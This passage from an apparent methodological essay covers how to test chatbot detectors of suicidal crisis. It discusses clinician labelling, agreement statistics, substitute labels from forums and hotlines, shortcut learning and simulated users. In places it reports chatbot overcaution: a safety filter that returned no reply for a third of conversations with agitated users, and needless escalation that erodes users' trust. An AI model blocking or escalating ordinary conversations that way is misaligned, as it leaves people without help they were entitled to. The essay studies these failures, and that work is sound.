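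The third common source of cases is existing data. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues drew 2,046 test inputs at random from a pool of about 239,000 in 12 public mental-health datasets, which mix counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. Of the 2,044 that received a label, 60.2% were no crisis and 18.6% were suicidal ideation. They write that this distribution mirrors real-world prevalence, but that can't be right for a public chatbot, since OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The data are more useful as a source of messages that resemble a crisis but aren't one, because even the no-crisis messages come from mental-health datasets.

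### Misses and needless alarms

A detector that flags every message has a sensitivity of 100%, so a test can't expose its false positives unless it includes users who are not in distress. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) includes only users in distress. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations, which cover 23 kinds of distress, from suicide planning to grief, and 77% of the conversations state the distress explicitly. This is acceptable for the benchmark's main purpose, grading the support a chatbot gives, but the benchmark can't show whether the chatbot also mistakes users who are fine, such as novelists, for suicidal ones.

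In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for grant applicants, Anthropic asks researchers to score two opposite failures in a model's replies: harming the user, and refusing or hedging where the model should have helped. The equivalent failures for a detector are missed crises and false alarms.

Farinhas and colleagues argue that needless escalation can damage users' trust and make them less willing to disclose. If so, too many false alarms would lead to missed crises later, because a detector has little evidence to use when people stop telling the chatbot how they feel.

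A safety filter can also make both errors at once. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user was growing more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A test that checked only for harmful replies would have passed the model in every conversation where it gave no reply.

### Who labels, and what they are allowed to see

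Farinhas and colleagues used licensed psychologists because labelling requires weighing intent, planning and context, and they doubt untrained workers can do this reliably. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used four experts whose backgrounds included psychology, mental-health practice and lived experience.

The people who write the cases should not label them, because a psychologist told to play a high-risk patient knows the intended label even if the text doesn't show the risk. For MindGuard, three other psychologists labelled the conversations. They could see the earlier messages, but they couldn't see the chatbot's reply to the current one until they had submitted a rating, because a helpline number in the reply would have been a strong hint.

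Hiding later messages matters for the same reason. Someone who has read Joel's seventh message will read his first differently. Farinhas and colleagues deliberately allowed hindsight in their training data by having an AI judge read the user's whole side of the conversation before labelling each message. Hindsight labels may be closer to the truth about the person, but a real-time detector should not be marked down for missing what only later messages reveal.

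Before labelling the test set, the clinicians should practise on a few dozen cases that won't be in it. They label these separately and compare answers, then the developer rewrites any rule that caused disagreement. Clinicians from different clinics bring different habits, and these are easiest to discover in a pilot.

Clinicians will still disagree on some messages. Majority vote is the usual way to settle these disagreements, and both the MindGuard and DistressBench teams used it. It is quick, but it gives a two-to-one split the same label as a unanimous verdict. MindGuard's three psychologists were unanimous on 94.4% of the 1,134 messages, so they split on about 64. Only about 42 messages have a final label of unsafe. Even if all 42 were split decisions, about 20 others would be labelled safe although one psychologist had rated them unsafe. A detector that flags one of these messages is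 marked as raising a false alarm, even though one of the psychologists also rated it unsafe.

A developer can limit the damage from disagreement among labellers by keeping every individual rating and scoring the detector separately on unanimous and contested cases. Labellers can also discuss the contested cases, though they may defer to the most senior person regardless of the merits. Statistical methods used later to correct imperfect labels also need the individual ratings.

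### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement is easy to misread. If crises are rare, two clinicians who label almost everything "no crisis" will agree nearly all the time without agreeing on a single crisis. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

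Observed disagreement is the share of paired ratings of the same message that differ. Expected disagreement is the share of pairs that would differ if they were drawn at random from all the ratings, regardless of message. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two clinicians label two sets of 100 messages.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say crisis | 45 | 2 |
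| Both say no crisis | 45 | 88 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |

In Set B, the clinicians gave 200 ratings, of which 14 were "crisis" (two for each of the 2 shared cases and one for each of the 10 disputed ones) and 186 were "no crisis". The expected disagreement is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the 200 would differ, which is 2 × 14 × 186 / (200 × 199), or about 0.13. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.13, or 0.24 using the unrounded expected disagreement.

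Researchers often follow Krippendorff in treating an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha works with any number of labellers and with missing ratings. It can also account for severity, so that confusing a plan with an intention counts as a smaller disagreement than confusing a wish with an attempt. Cohen's kappa, for two labellers, and Fleiss' kappa, for several, correct for chance agreement in a similar way.

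The MindGuard labels have an alpha of 0.57, which Farinhas and colleagues attribute to the imbalance between safe and unsafe messages. The arithmetic supports this explanation. Unanimity on 94.4% of messages gives an alpha of 0.57 if about 4.5% of the individual ratings were unsafe, but would give about 0.93 if half had been.

For crisis labels, a low alpha can be a real warning. In Set B, at least one clinician saw a crisis in 12 messages, and they agreed on 2 of them. A developer measuring sensitivity needs the labels on those 12 messages to be right. Rein and colleagues come close to calling a low value harmless, which is fair for the labels they studied, on whether a reply moralised. Their clinicians gave the same verdict on 85.9% of the criteria about moralising, but kappa was only 0.21 because almost no replies moralised. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.83 for the same ratings.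 For crisis labels, a developer should publish the raw agreement, alpha and the number of positives on which the labellers agreed.

### Where clinicians disagree

The four experts in the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues labelled 206 inputs and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. Much of the disagreement was about where anxiety becomes a crisis. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. They also often disagreed about risk-taking, but seldom confused the other categories. A developer that only wants to detect suicidal thoughts may therefore get higher agreement than the overall figure.

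The experts labelled only those 206 inputs. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the 2,046 test inputs. It had agreed with the experts slightly better than two other models did. Its average kappa with them was 0.65, higher than the experts' 0.55 with one another, but a model can match a group's average opinion and share its mistakes, so this doesn't make it a better judge than the experts. It also gave nearly the same labels when it repeated the task (a kappa of 0.94), though those labels could be consistently wrong.

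OpenAI published the best-known clinician ratings in October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies to serious mental-health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Because they rated whether replies were desirable, their ratings don't show whether clinicians could agree that a user was suicidal, and can't serve as reference labels for a detector.

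Converting the 71% to 77% agreement into alpha also requires knowing what share of the replies the clinicians approved. If they approved half, chance agreement would be 50% and alpha would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and alpha would be below 0.3.

Rein and colleagues looked into the causes of disagreement more closely than most. Three clinicians checked replies to 75 of their conversations against specific criteria, giving 2,908 judgements with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement was lowest, at 75.1%, on whether the reply had recognised the user's distress. It was slightly lower where users stated their distress openly (74.0%) than where they implied it (79.3%), so subtle distress doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Quoting the user's own words in the criterion made no difference. The researchers concluded that their instructions were at fault.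 With a criterion such as "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt", it is unclear whether the reply must name the danger or may just act on it.

The same clinicians also rated how safe each reply was, but the kappa was about 0.03, and the researchers dropped those ratings. Lopsided ratings could explain some of the low kappa, as they did for moralising, but a broad question like "is this safe?" also leaves each clinician to choose their own standard. Clinicians should agree much more on whether the user states a wish to be dead than on whether the user is at risk.

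### Scoring recognition and response separately

DistressBench also shows the limits of a single overall score. Each conversation has 6 to 20 criteria, which a model drafted from clinicians' notes and the clinicians then heavily rewrote. The criteria cover seven areas, including identifying the distress, calming the user and offering suitable resources. Rein and colleagues ran 25 models three times each and had three AI judges grade the final reply. The best model earned 88.4% of the available marks and the median model 71.4%.

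The models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 graded conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), they still missed at least one resource that the clinicians had asked for, so a developer who inferred a good response from good recognition would have been wrong in those cases. Even the strongest model missed at least one resource in 15.9% of the conversations where it had recognised the crisis.

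The researchers coded 200 of the conversations that missed a resource and found that 94.5% still gave the user some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The other 5.5% offered no route, which suggests that about 2% of the recognised crises ended without one. That is far lower than the headline figure, but not trivial. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model had offered a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, which was the only one that counted.

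A model may be able to spot a crisis when asked to look for one and still not act on it in conversation. In the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was the best of three models at classifying messages, but its replies had the lowest average score among five models. Its replies to suicidal users averaged 3.7 out of 5, against 4.9 for GPT-5 nano. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria in its own DistressBench replies, yet it was one of the three judges whose combined verdicts best matched the clinicians' verdicts.

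This is a problem for any test that infers recognition from the reply. Farinhas and colleagues ran simulated attacks in which a patient played by a language model reveals a crisis partway through a chat. They counted the crisis as undetected if the system carried on without a safety step such as offering crisis resources. Adding one of their classifiers cut this failure rate from 25.1% to 7.6% for one chatbot, but some of the original 25.1% may have been crises that the chatbot noticed and handled badly.

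If a separate classifier detects crises, the developer can log its flag for each message, score the flags against the clinicians' labels, and grade the chatbot's replies separately. If the chatbot is the only detector, the developer can ask it afterwards whether the user was in crisis. This tests whether the chatbot can recognise a crisis when asked, so the developer still needs to check whether the original reply showed any recognition.

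### Anthropic's advice and the size of the test

Anthropic advises researchers to define exactly what they measure, cover several levels of severity, avoid scenarios chosen for shock value, involve clinical experts, and check AI graders against human ones. As a rough guide, it suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several turns and at least 1,000 for simpler tests with one. The three datasets follow this advice unevenly:

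| | Farinhas and colleagues | Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,134 messages in 67 conversations | 2,046 inputs | 718 conversations, 419 with several turns |
| Source of cases | Psychologists playing patients | Public datasets | Clinicians and crisis counsellors |
| Source of crisis labels | Three psychologists | GPT-4o mini, checked on 206 other inputs | The writers' own categories |
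| Share without a crisis | 96.3% of messages | 60.2% | None |
| Agreement among experts | Alpha 0.57, on users' messages | Kappa 0.55, on users' messages | Kappa 0.64, on models' replies |

Anthropic also warns against letting a model grade itself or related models. GPT-4o mini labelled the inputs in the second dataset, answered them, and graded every model's answers, including its own. It gave itself the lowest average, so there is no sign of self-preference, but the closely related GPT-5 nano scored highest. Rein and colleagues handled this problem better by grading the replies again with three different judges, which produced almost the same ranking.

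None of the three evaluates a consumer chatbot as people use it, although Anthropic asks that the test environment match the product. DistressBench also fixes the user's messages in advance, so the user can't react to what the chatbot says. Nearly all of its longer scripts have exactly three user messages. VERA-MH, another benchmark, uses simulated users instead of fixed scripts.

Sensitivity depends only on the positives in a test set, so the total number of items is the wrong thing to count. Anthropic's count uses that total, and by it the MindGuard test set is too small and the other two are large enough. The MindGuard test set has about 20 messages labelled as self-harm. If a detector caught 18 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The true uncertainty is greater if several of the messages come from the same conversation.

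The published comparison of classifiers rests on similarly few cases. Farinhas and colleagues report that their larger specialised model wrongly flags 3.1% of safe messages when it catches 90% of unsafe ones, and 5.4% when it catches 95%. The best general-purpose classifier they tested, Llama Guard 3 8B, wrongly flags 6.6% and 8.8% at the same detection rates. With about 42 unsafe messages of both kinds, catching 95% instead of 90% means catching about two more messages. The specialised model is probably better, but these figures alone are not enough to choose a threshold.

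Anthropic's minimum of 100 conversations has the same weakness. If half are positive, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a confidence interval from about 79% to 96%, and dividing the 50 positives among four severity levels leaves about a dozen in each. With 100 positives, the interval narrows to between 83% and 94%. A developer that wants this precision at each of the four levels (a wish to be dead, active thoughts, plans and intent) needs about 400 positive conversations from different simulated or real people, plus a few hundred look-alikes to measure false alarms.

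## Using substitute labels from forums, questionnaires and crisis lines

Producing four hundred positive conversations, each labelled by several clinicians, is slow and expensive. Researchers who detect mental illness or suicide risk from text have often used cheaper substitute labels that already exist, such as membership of a support forum or a crisis worker's notes. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) still lists reliance on such labels as a common limitation of the field.

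The main substitutes measure quite different things:

| Substitute | What it measures | Closest target | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a support forum | Interest in the subject | Words, loosely | People in crisis who post elsewhere or nowhere |
| Self-declared diagnosis | Willingness to announce an illness | Present state, distantly | Undiagnosed and private people |
| Expert or crowd ratings of posts | A reader's impression of the text | Words | People who don't write about their distress in public |
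| Suicide item of the PHQ-9 | A person's own answer about the past two weeks | Present state | People who skip the question or deny such thoughts |
| Ratings by crisis-line staff | A trained worker's judgement after a conversation | Present state, or imminent danger if staff rate urgency | People who never call |

None of these labels records a later attempt or death. That requires following people up, which some crisis lines do. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024) concerns a Beijing hotline that offers follow-up support, and its prediction target is suicidal acts.

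### Support forums and self-declared diagnoses

A researcher who treats every member of a suicide-support forum as suicidal will count a woman as a case even if she posts there to ask how to help her brother. Her brother will be counted as a non-case if he has never visited the forum.

Labels that come with public datasets can be just as poor. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues merged 12 datasets, about 1,250 texts (0.5%) already had labels such as self-harm or suicidal ideation. The researchers read a sample, found that the labels were often wrong, and discarded all of them.

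Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested substitutes of this kind on people whose diagnoses were known. The illness was schizophrenia, so the results only apply to suicide by analogy. They trained four models:

- One used 861 Twitter followers of a schizophrenia support organisation and counted every follower as having the illness.
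- One used 412 people who had announced a diagnosis on Twitter.
- One used 153 people whose announcements two psychiatrists had judged genuine.
- One used 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers.

Each Twitter group had a comparison group of other Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and followers. Ernala and colleagues first tested each model by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. They then tested all four models on another 20 patients and nine volunteers. The AUC in the table is the same measure as the C index, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

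| Trained on | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged | Volunteers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Declared diagnoses | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Diagnoses judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

In cross-validation, the model trained on followers looked like the best of the four. On actual patients it was much worse than guessing, because it usually ranked healthy volunteers above them. Having psychiatrists check the announcements raised the AUC only to about chance.

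Nine volunteers are too few to give exact figures. The collapse may also be partly due to a change of platform, since 99% of the posts in the clinical dataset came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues found that the language on the two platforms was similar, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The model trained on patients was never tested on a new platform, and the mix of platforms in its data may even have improved its results. In the clinical dataset, 83% of the patients had supplied Facebook data, compared with 58% of the volunteers. A program that guessed "patient" for everyone with Facebook data, using no other information, would have an AUC of about 0.62. The real model did better than that, but some of its success could still have come from this difference in platforms, which clinical labels do not remove.

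### Ratings of posts and the PHQ-9

Researchers can also label forum users by having people read their posts, rather than by which forum they belong to. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) did this in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* for the University of Maryland's Reddit dataset, in which either experts or crowd workers rated each of 866 users on a four-level scale from no risk to severe risk. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.81 among the experts and 0.55 among the crowd workers. Experts can therefore agree quite well on what a person's posts show. The crowd workers' agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, so a single crowd worker's rating is a poor reference label.

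Even when experts agree, they may be wrong about the person. According to the project's own page, Computational Linguistics and Information Processing's *Assessment of Suicidality in Social Media Interaction*, clinicians lack measures with good predictive validity even for assessments in person. Someone reading posts has less information. The psychiatrists who checked the Twitter announcements for Ernala and colleagues saw 21 posts per person and no medical history. I would use expert ratings of posts to test whether a detector recognises suicidal statements, not to determine who was in danger.

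The PHQ-9 is a nine-question depression questionnaire that people answer about themselves. Its last question asks how often, over the past two weeks, they have been bothered by thoughts that they would be better off dead or of hurting themselves. Someone who injures themselves without any wish to die can truthfully give the same answer as someone who is suicidal, so the question combines at least two things that a crisis definition may need to separate.

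The two-week period causes trouble as well. If Joel answered "several days" on Sunday night, a researcher who used this as a label would have to attach it to everything he typed in the past fortnight, including any request for a recipe. The detector would then appear to miss a crisis in conversations that contained no sign of one. The item is better suited to labelling people than messages, and it only works for those who answer honestly. (Questionnaires given to a chatbot's own users raise further problems, including who chooses to reply.)

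### Ratings made by crisis-line staff

Crisis line labels come closest to a clinician's interview, because a trained worker talks to the person and can ask about suicide directly. Researchers have recently built several datasets from real calls.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025) gave 64 language models the transcripts of 540 calls made in 2023 to a hotline in Hangzhou, China. After each call, the operator had recorded whether the caller was depressed, had suicidal thoughts, had a suicide plan and was at high risk. Deng and colleagues compared the models' answers with these labels using F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV. F1 is easy to misread, so the last column below shows the F1 a program would get by flagging every call.

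| Operators' label | Calls with the label | Reported F1 | F1 from flagging every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 233 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 305 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Suicide plan | 196 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| High risk | 270 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

The models did clearly better than chance, though 0.71 makes their result for mood look much better than it is. Two trained operators who read the transcripts without hearing the calls did better than the models on mood and suicidal thoughts, but the models did at least as well as the operators on plans and overall risk.

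Half of the calls are high-risk because Deng and colleagues paired each high-risk call with a similar one that was not. The hotline received 21,527 calls that year, so the 270 high-risk calls are about 1.3% of the total. A model with 91% sensitivity and 91% specificity would have an F1 of 0.91 on the balanced set but about 0.2 at a base rate of 1.3%.

The definition of high risk is a bigger problem for anyone using these labels for a chatbot. In the instructions given to the models, a call is not high-risk if conversation can relieve the caller's distress or if a referral to longer-term help is enough. A caller who rang in acute danger and calmed down after half an hour could count as a negative. A chatbot's detector should flag that person in the first few minutes, but under these labels the flag would count as a false alarm.

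For *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), Ma, El Hachem and colleagues worked with Lebanon's national lifeline, where operators record answers to the Columbia scale. They started with 987 transcripts of calls lasting five to ten minutes. Only 545 matched a service record, and 383 remained after they removed calls with conflicting records, unclear labels or incomplete translations. Operators often hadn't recorded answers to all five items on suicidal thinking. Ma and colleagues dropped a call if the missing answers could have changed its label, because treating a blank as "no" would have created false negatives.

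Ma and colleagues trained language models on most of the calls and tested them on the rest. On English translations, their main model found 16 of the 18 high-risk calls, in which the caller had mentioned a method, an intention or a plan, and raised six false alarms among the other 42. For the milder category, a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts, it found 30 of 39 and raised nine false alarms among 36. With so few calls, the difference between the categories could be due to chance. They suggest that milder thoughts are harder to detect because callers express them indirectly, in words that overlap with ordinary distress. Most of what Joel writes is indirect in this way.

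They also acknowledge that a model trained this way can at best reproduce the operators' judgement, including their mistakes, because nobody observed what the callers did later. The callers also differ from chatbot users in that they had decided to ring a crisis line and expected questions about how they felt, whereas Joel wanted help with a message to his manager.

### Shortcut learning and how to check for it

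A model can score well by learning features that correlate with the label in one dataset but have little to do with distress. Researchers call this shortcut learning. If every positive example comes from a suicide-support forum and every negative one from a cooking forum, a model can separate them by topic, post length or how members greet each other.

Ernala and colleagues found this when they looked at the words their models relied on. For the model trained on followers, "mental health", "illness" and "stigma" were strong evidence of schizophrenia, and swearing was evidence against it. The model missed a patient who swore a lot and flagged a healthy volunteer who had written about a "mental screenshot of notes". It had learned how people write when they discuss mental illness or seek support on Twitter, which the patients rarely did. The choice of comparison group probably contributed,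 because they had excluded anyone who mentioned schizophrenia when selecting the Twitter controls, so talking about the illness distinguished the groups by design.

A model trained on hotline calls can also learn shortcuts. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) describes 154 calls to a Chinese hotline that two experts rated for severity. The crisis calls tended to be longer, so a model could identify them from length alone. That shortcut would fail on a chatbot, where someone in crisis may type two sentences and leave.

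The most obvious check is to **test on another source**. A developer who trained a detector on one forum can try it on a different forum, hotline transcripts and chatbot conversations. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the detector used a shortcut, since the new cases may be harder or their labels worse. Training a second model on the new source, as Ernala and colleagues did with the patients, helps show what accuracy was possible there.

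Developers can also match topics, so that the negatives resemble the positives in everything except the target. If the data includes suicidal posts about divorce, it should also include non-suicidal posts about divorce. Deng and colleagues matched their calls for time, gender, marital status and type of call, which removes some shortcuts but leaves others, such as length. Developers can test for a suspected shortcut by training a crude model on it alone. If a model that sees only the number of words does nearly as well as the full detector, the full detector's score is little evidence that it detects crisis.

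**Removing telltale words** is harder. Evaluators can delete the forum's name, its stock phrases and any search terms used to collect the posts, but the word "suicide" is often real evidence, and a detector should react when someone says they are suicidal. The danger is that it reacts only to such explicit statements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, wrote 1,308 test cases in which the suicidal thoughts are only implied, and eight models in wide use at the time struggled with them. Joel's fourth message, about his sister having an easier year without him, would be a good addition to such a test.

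Finally, a developer can **compare with a small clinical sample**. Ernala and colleagues needed only 20 patients to show that the model trained on followers performed badly. It flagged two of them, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is only about 30%. A sample this small can show that a detector fails badly but, like the 20 or so self-harm messages in the MindGuard test set, it can't establish that a detector works well.

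### A crisis detector checked on 40 Reddit posts

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots as therapists for simulated patients with alcohol problems. A language model screened each patient message for crisis. To check this detector, they ran it on 40 Reddit posts, ten for each of four labels: imminent harm to self, imminent harm to others, severe psychological decompensation (such as losing touch with reality) and no crisis.

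The paper reports an accuracy of 93%. For the "no crisis" label, it reports a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1.00, and interprets these as a slight tendency towards false positives and a desirable safety bias. The figures show the opposite. A recall of 1.00 means that all ten non-crisis posts were labelled correctly. A precision of 0.77 means that these ten were 77% of the posts labelled "no crisis", so 13 posts had that label (10 / 0.77), and the other three must have been crises that the model missed.

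| | Detector: crisis | Detector: no crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis posts | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-crisis posts | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The detector missed 10% of the crises and raised no false alarms. The other results confirm this. Recall for decompensation was 0.70, which accounts for the three missed posts, and precision was 1.00 for all three kinds of crisis.

The direction of the detector's errors affects the main study because Steenstra and colleagues graded a chatbot's crisis response only after the detector had found a crisis. A missed crisis isn't counted, and the chatbot's response to it isn't graded. These results suggest that the crisis counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because the detector seems to miss crises more often than it raises false alarms.

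I wouldn't treat the 10% miss rate as a reliable estimate. With 27 of 30 crises found, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 74% to 97%. Zero false alarms in ten posts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 28%.

The labels are also uncertain because they came from the choice of forum and the researchers' own selection. The three missed posts came from forums about psychosis and hallucinations, where people may describe their symptoms without being in immediate danger, so the detector could have been right about some of them. The researchers filtered the posts about harming others for explicit violent words. A search for the same words would have found all ten, so the perfect score for that label is little evidence that the detector understood the posts. Using r/depression for both suicidal and non-crisis posts was a better choice because it makes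 the topic less useful for telling them apart. But the non-crisis posts also came from r/mindfulness, and many of those are probably easy to distinguish from crisis posts.

### When a substitute is good enough

The answer depends on what the developer wants to do with it.

Substitute labels are good enough for training a detector if they improve its results on separate conversations labelled by clinicians. They can contain many errors, because testing against the clinicians' labels will show whether those errors did any harm. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), for example, three language models labelled about 4,000 training examples by majority vote, while clinicians labelled the benchmark. Training on the automatic labels improved the detectors' results by up to 5.7 percentage points.

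Substitute labels used to compare detectors must rank them in roughly the same order as clinicians' labels would. A developer can check this by scoring several detectors against both kinds of label on a small sample. The substitute labels used by Ernala and colleagues would have failed this check, since the model with the highest AUC in cross-validation came last on real patients and the one with the lowest came first. Even labels that pass may overrate a detector trained on the same kind of label, so that detector needs a separate check.

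To support a claim about users, a developer also has to measure how often the substitute label disagrees with the actual target in a sample of people who resemble those users. With hotline data alone, a developer could say that its detector finds 90% of the calls that operators rated high-risk, but it would need evidence from conversations like Joel's to say that the detector finds 90% of suicidal chatbot users.

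## Testing with simulated users and replayed conversations

A developer with too few conversations like Joel's can generate more by having a language model play the user in chats with the chatbot under test. It can also cut off a real conversation partway and have a different chatbot write the next reply. Both methods cover long conversations cheaply without exposing anyone in crisis to an untested system.

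### Building a simulated Joel

The developer starts by writing a profile. Joel's might describe a 34-year-old who separated from his partner in the spring, sleeps badly and ignores his sister's calls. It would also specify his risk level (active suicidal thoughts, no stated plan), how open he is (guarded, so he mentions these thoughts only late in the conversation or when asked) and why he opens the app (the note to his manager).

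A language model receives the profile and instructions about style. It exchanges messages with the chatbot, which has no access to the profile, until it ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit. A clinician or an AI judge then grades the transcript, and the developer logs any flags from a separate classifier.

The profile also serves as the reference label. The developer wrote Joel to be already in crisis when he asks about his shifts, something nobody could know about a real user. A simulation can therefore test a detector against the user's present state from the first message. But this only works if the model playing Joel shows what the profile describes. If it never hints at suicidal thoughts, the developer will blame the detector for missing a crisis that no reader could have seen.

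VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark from the mental-health company Spring Health, follows this procedure for suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 100 user profiles, 30 at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. The researchers assigned other traits, such as age, isolation and openness, at random, and clinicians checked the results. To discourage stereotypes, the researchers left race out of the profiles and withheld the users' names from the model.

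Belli and colleagues needed several attempts to get the model to write like a chatbot user. Early simulated users wrote grammatical messages of several paragraphs, described their own moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers then told the model to leave the conversation when further replies seemed unlikely to be useful, and many simulated users left in apparent frustration.

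An AI judge answers up to 35 questions about each transcript, starting with the most serious faults. Its answers determine ratings for whether the chatbot detected potential risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of an AI. Belli and colleagues warn against using the detection rating alone as a measure of detection accuracy. A chatbot can fail it either by not recognising a suicidal statement or by not responding to one, and the rating doesn't distinguish between these failures. VERA-MH grades only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups, so a banner like Anthropic's would earn no credit.

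### How far clinicians and AI judges agree

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten profiles. Three models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3) each played all ten profiles against three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro), which produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three of six licensed clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had taken part. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha.

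| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the clinicians' majority | 0.81 |
| Each of four AI judges, with the clinicians' majority | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The four AI judges with one another | 0.78 |
| Each AI judge with itself over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| AI judges' sensitivity to replies with high potential for harm | 77% to 85% |

The clinicians agreed fairly well, but when two of them differed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. One different answer can cause this split, because a single serious fault is enough for the worst rating. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the scoring guide, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less.

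The last row of the table matters more than the alphas, because it shows that the AI judges missed between 15% and 23% of the failures that most clinicians considered potentially harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but the lowest sensitivity (77.4%), while GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and the highest sensitivity (84.9%). There were only about 100 such majority ratings, so the two judges differed by seven or eight, which could be due to chance. Still, a developer that chose the judge with the highest alpha would have chosen the one that missed the most potentially harmful failures.

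GPT-4o's harshest grading of the chatbots was for the question Joel's chatbot asked after his sixth message. In half of the 90 conversations, GPT-4o found that the chatbot had failed to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe.

### Simulated users who depart from their profiles

The clinicians also rated the simulated users. Bentley and colleagues excluded one clinician's answers here, because that person had helped to write the profiles.

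The clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the profile 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician saw less risk than the profile specified. Such mismatches make a detector look worse than it is. For example, if 20 of 100 simulated suicidal users show no sign of risk, a detector that catches 90% of the other 80 finds 72, and the developer reports a sensitivity of 72% rather than 90%.

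The clinicians' ratings of openness matched the profiles much less often, only 36.5% of the time. The profiles had three levels of openness, so if they were equally common, random ratings would have matched about a third of the time. The clinicians rated openness too high about as often as too low, which suggests that the instruction had hardly any effect. Some of the mismatch may come from the clinicians, because "moderate" openness is a vague category. But in 25 of the 178 ratings, the clinician and the profile were at opposite ends of the scale.

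Simulated users who don't stay guarded undermine the hardest part of the test. Most detectors should recognise a user who announces a plan, but the difficult users are those who talk about their shifts, their sleep and the dog. A detector might catch 95% of open users but only 50% of guarded ones. If a developer runs 100 profiles marked "guarded" and only 40 stay guarded, the detector would catch 20 of those 40 and 57 of the 60 who talk freely. The developer would see a 77% detection rate and conclude that the detector copes reasonably well with guarded users, when it misses half of them.

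The mix of open and guarded conversations may still be about right, since some users marked "open" will hold back. In the VERA-MH conversations, 27.4% of the clinicians' openness ratings were "low". A developer can therefore still compare the two groups by sorting transcripts by clinicians' ratings instead of the users' profiles, as long as enough guarded conversations remain.

The clinicians rated the simulated users' realism at an average of 3.43 out of 5 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. The communication score ranged from 2.52 when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user to 3.21 when Gemini 3 did. Clinicians mentioned repetition as the least realistic habit, and the team has since changed the simulation so that the simulated users remember what they have already written.

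### SIM-VAIL and users who keep pushing

Simulated users can also be too persistent. SIM-VAIL, an auditing framework published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, uses Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model probes another for bad behaviour. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as playing down symptoms or seeking permission for something risky. They ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times against each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

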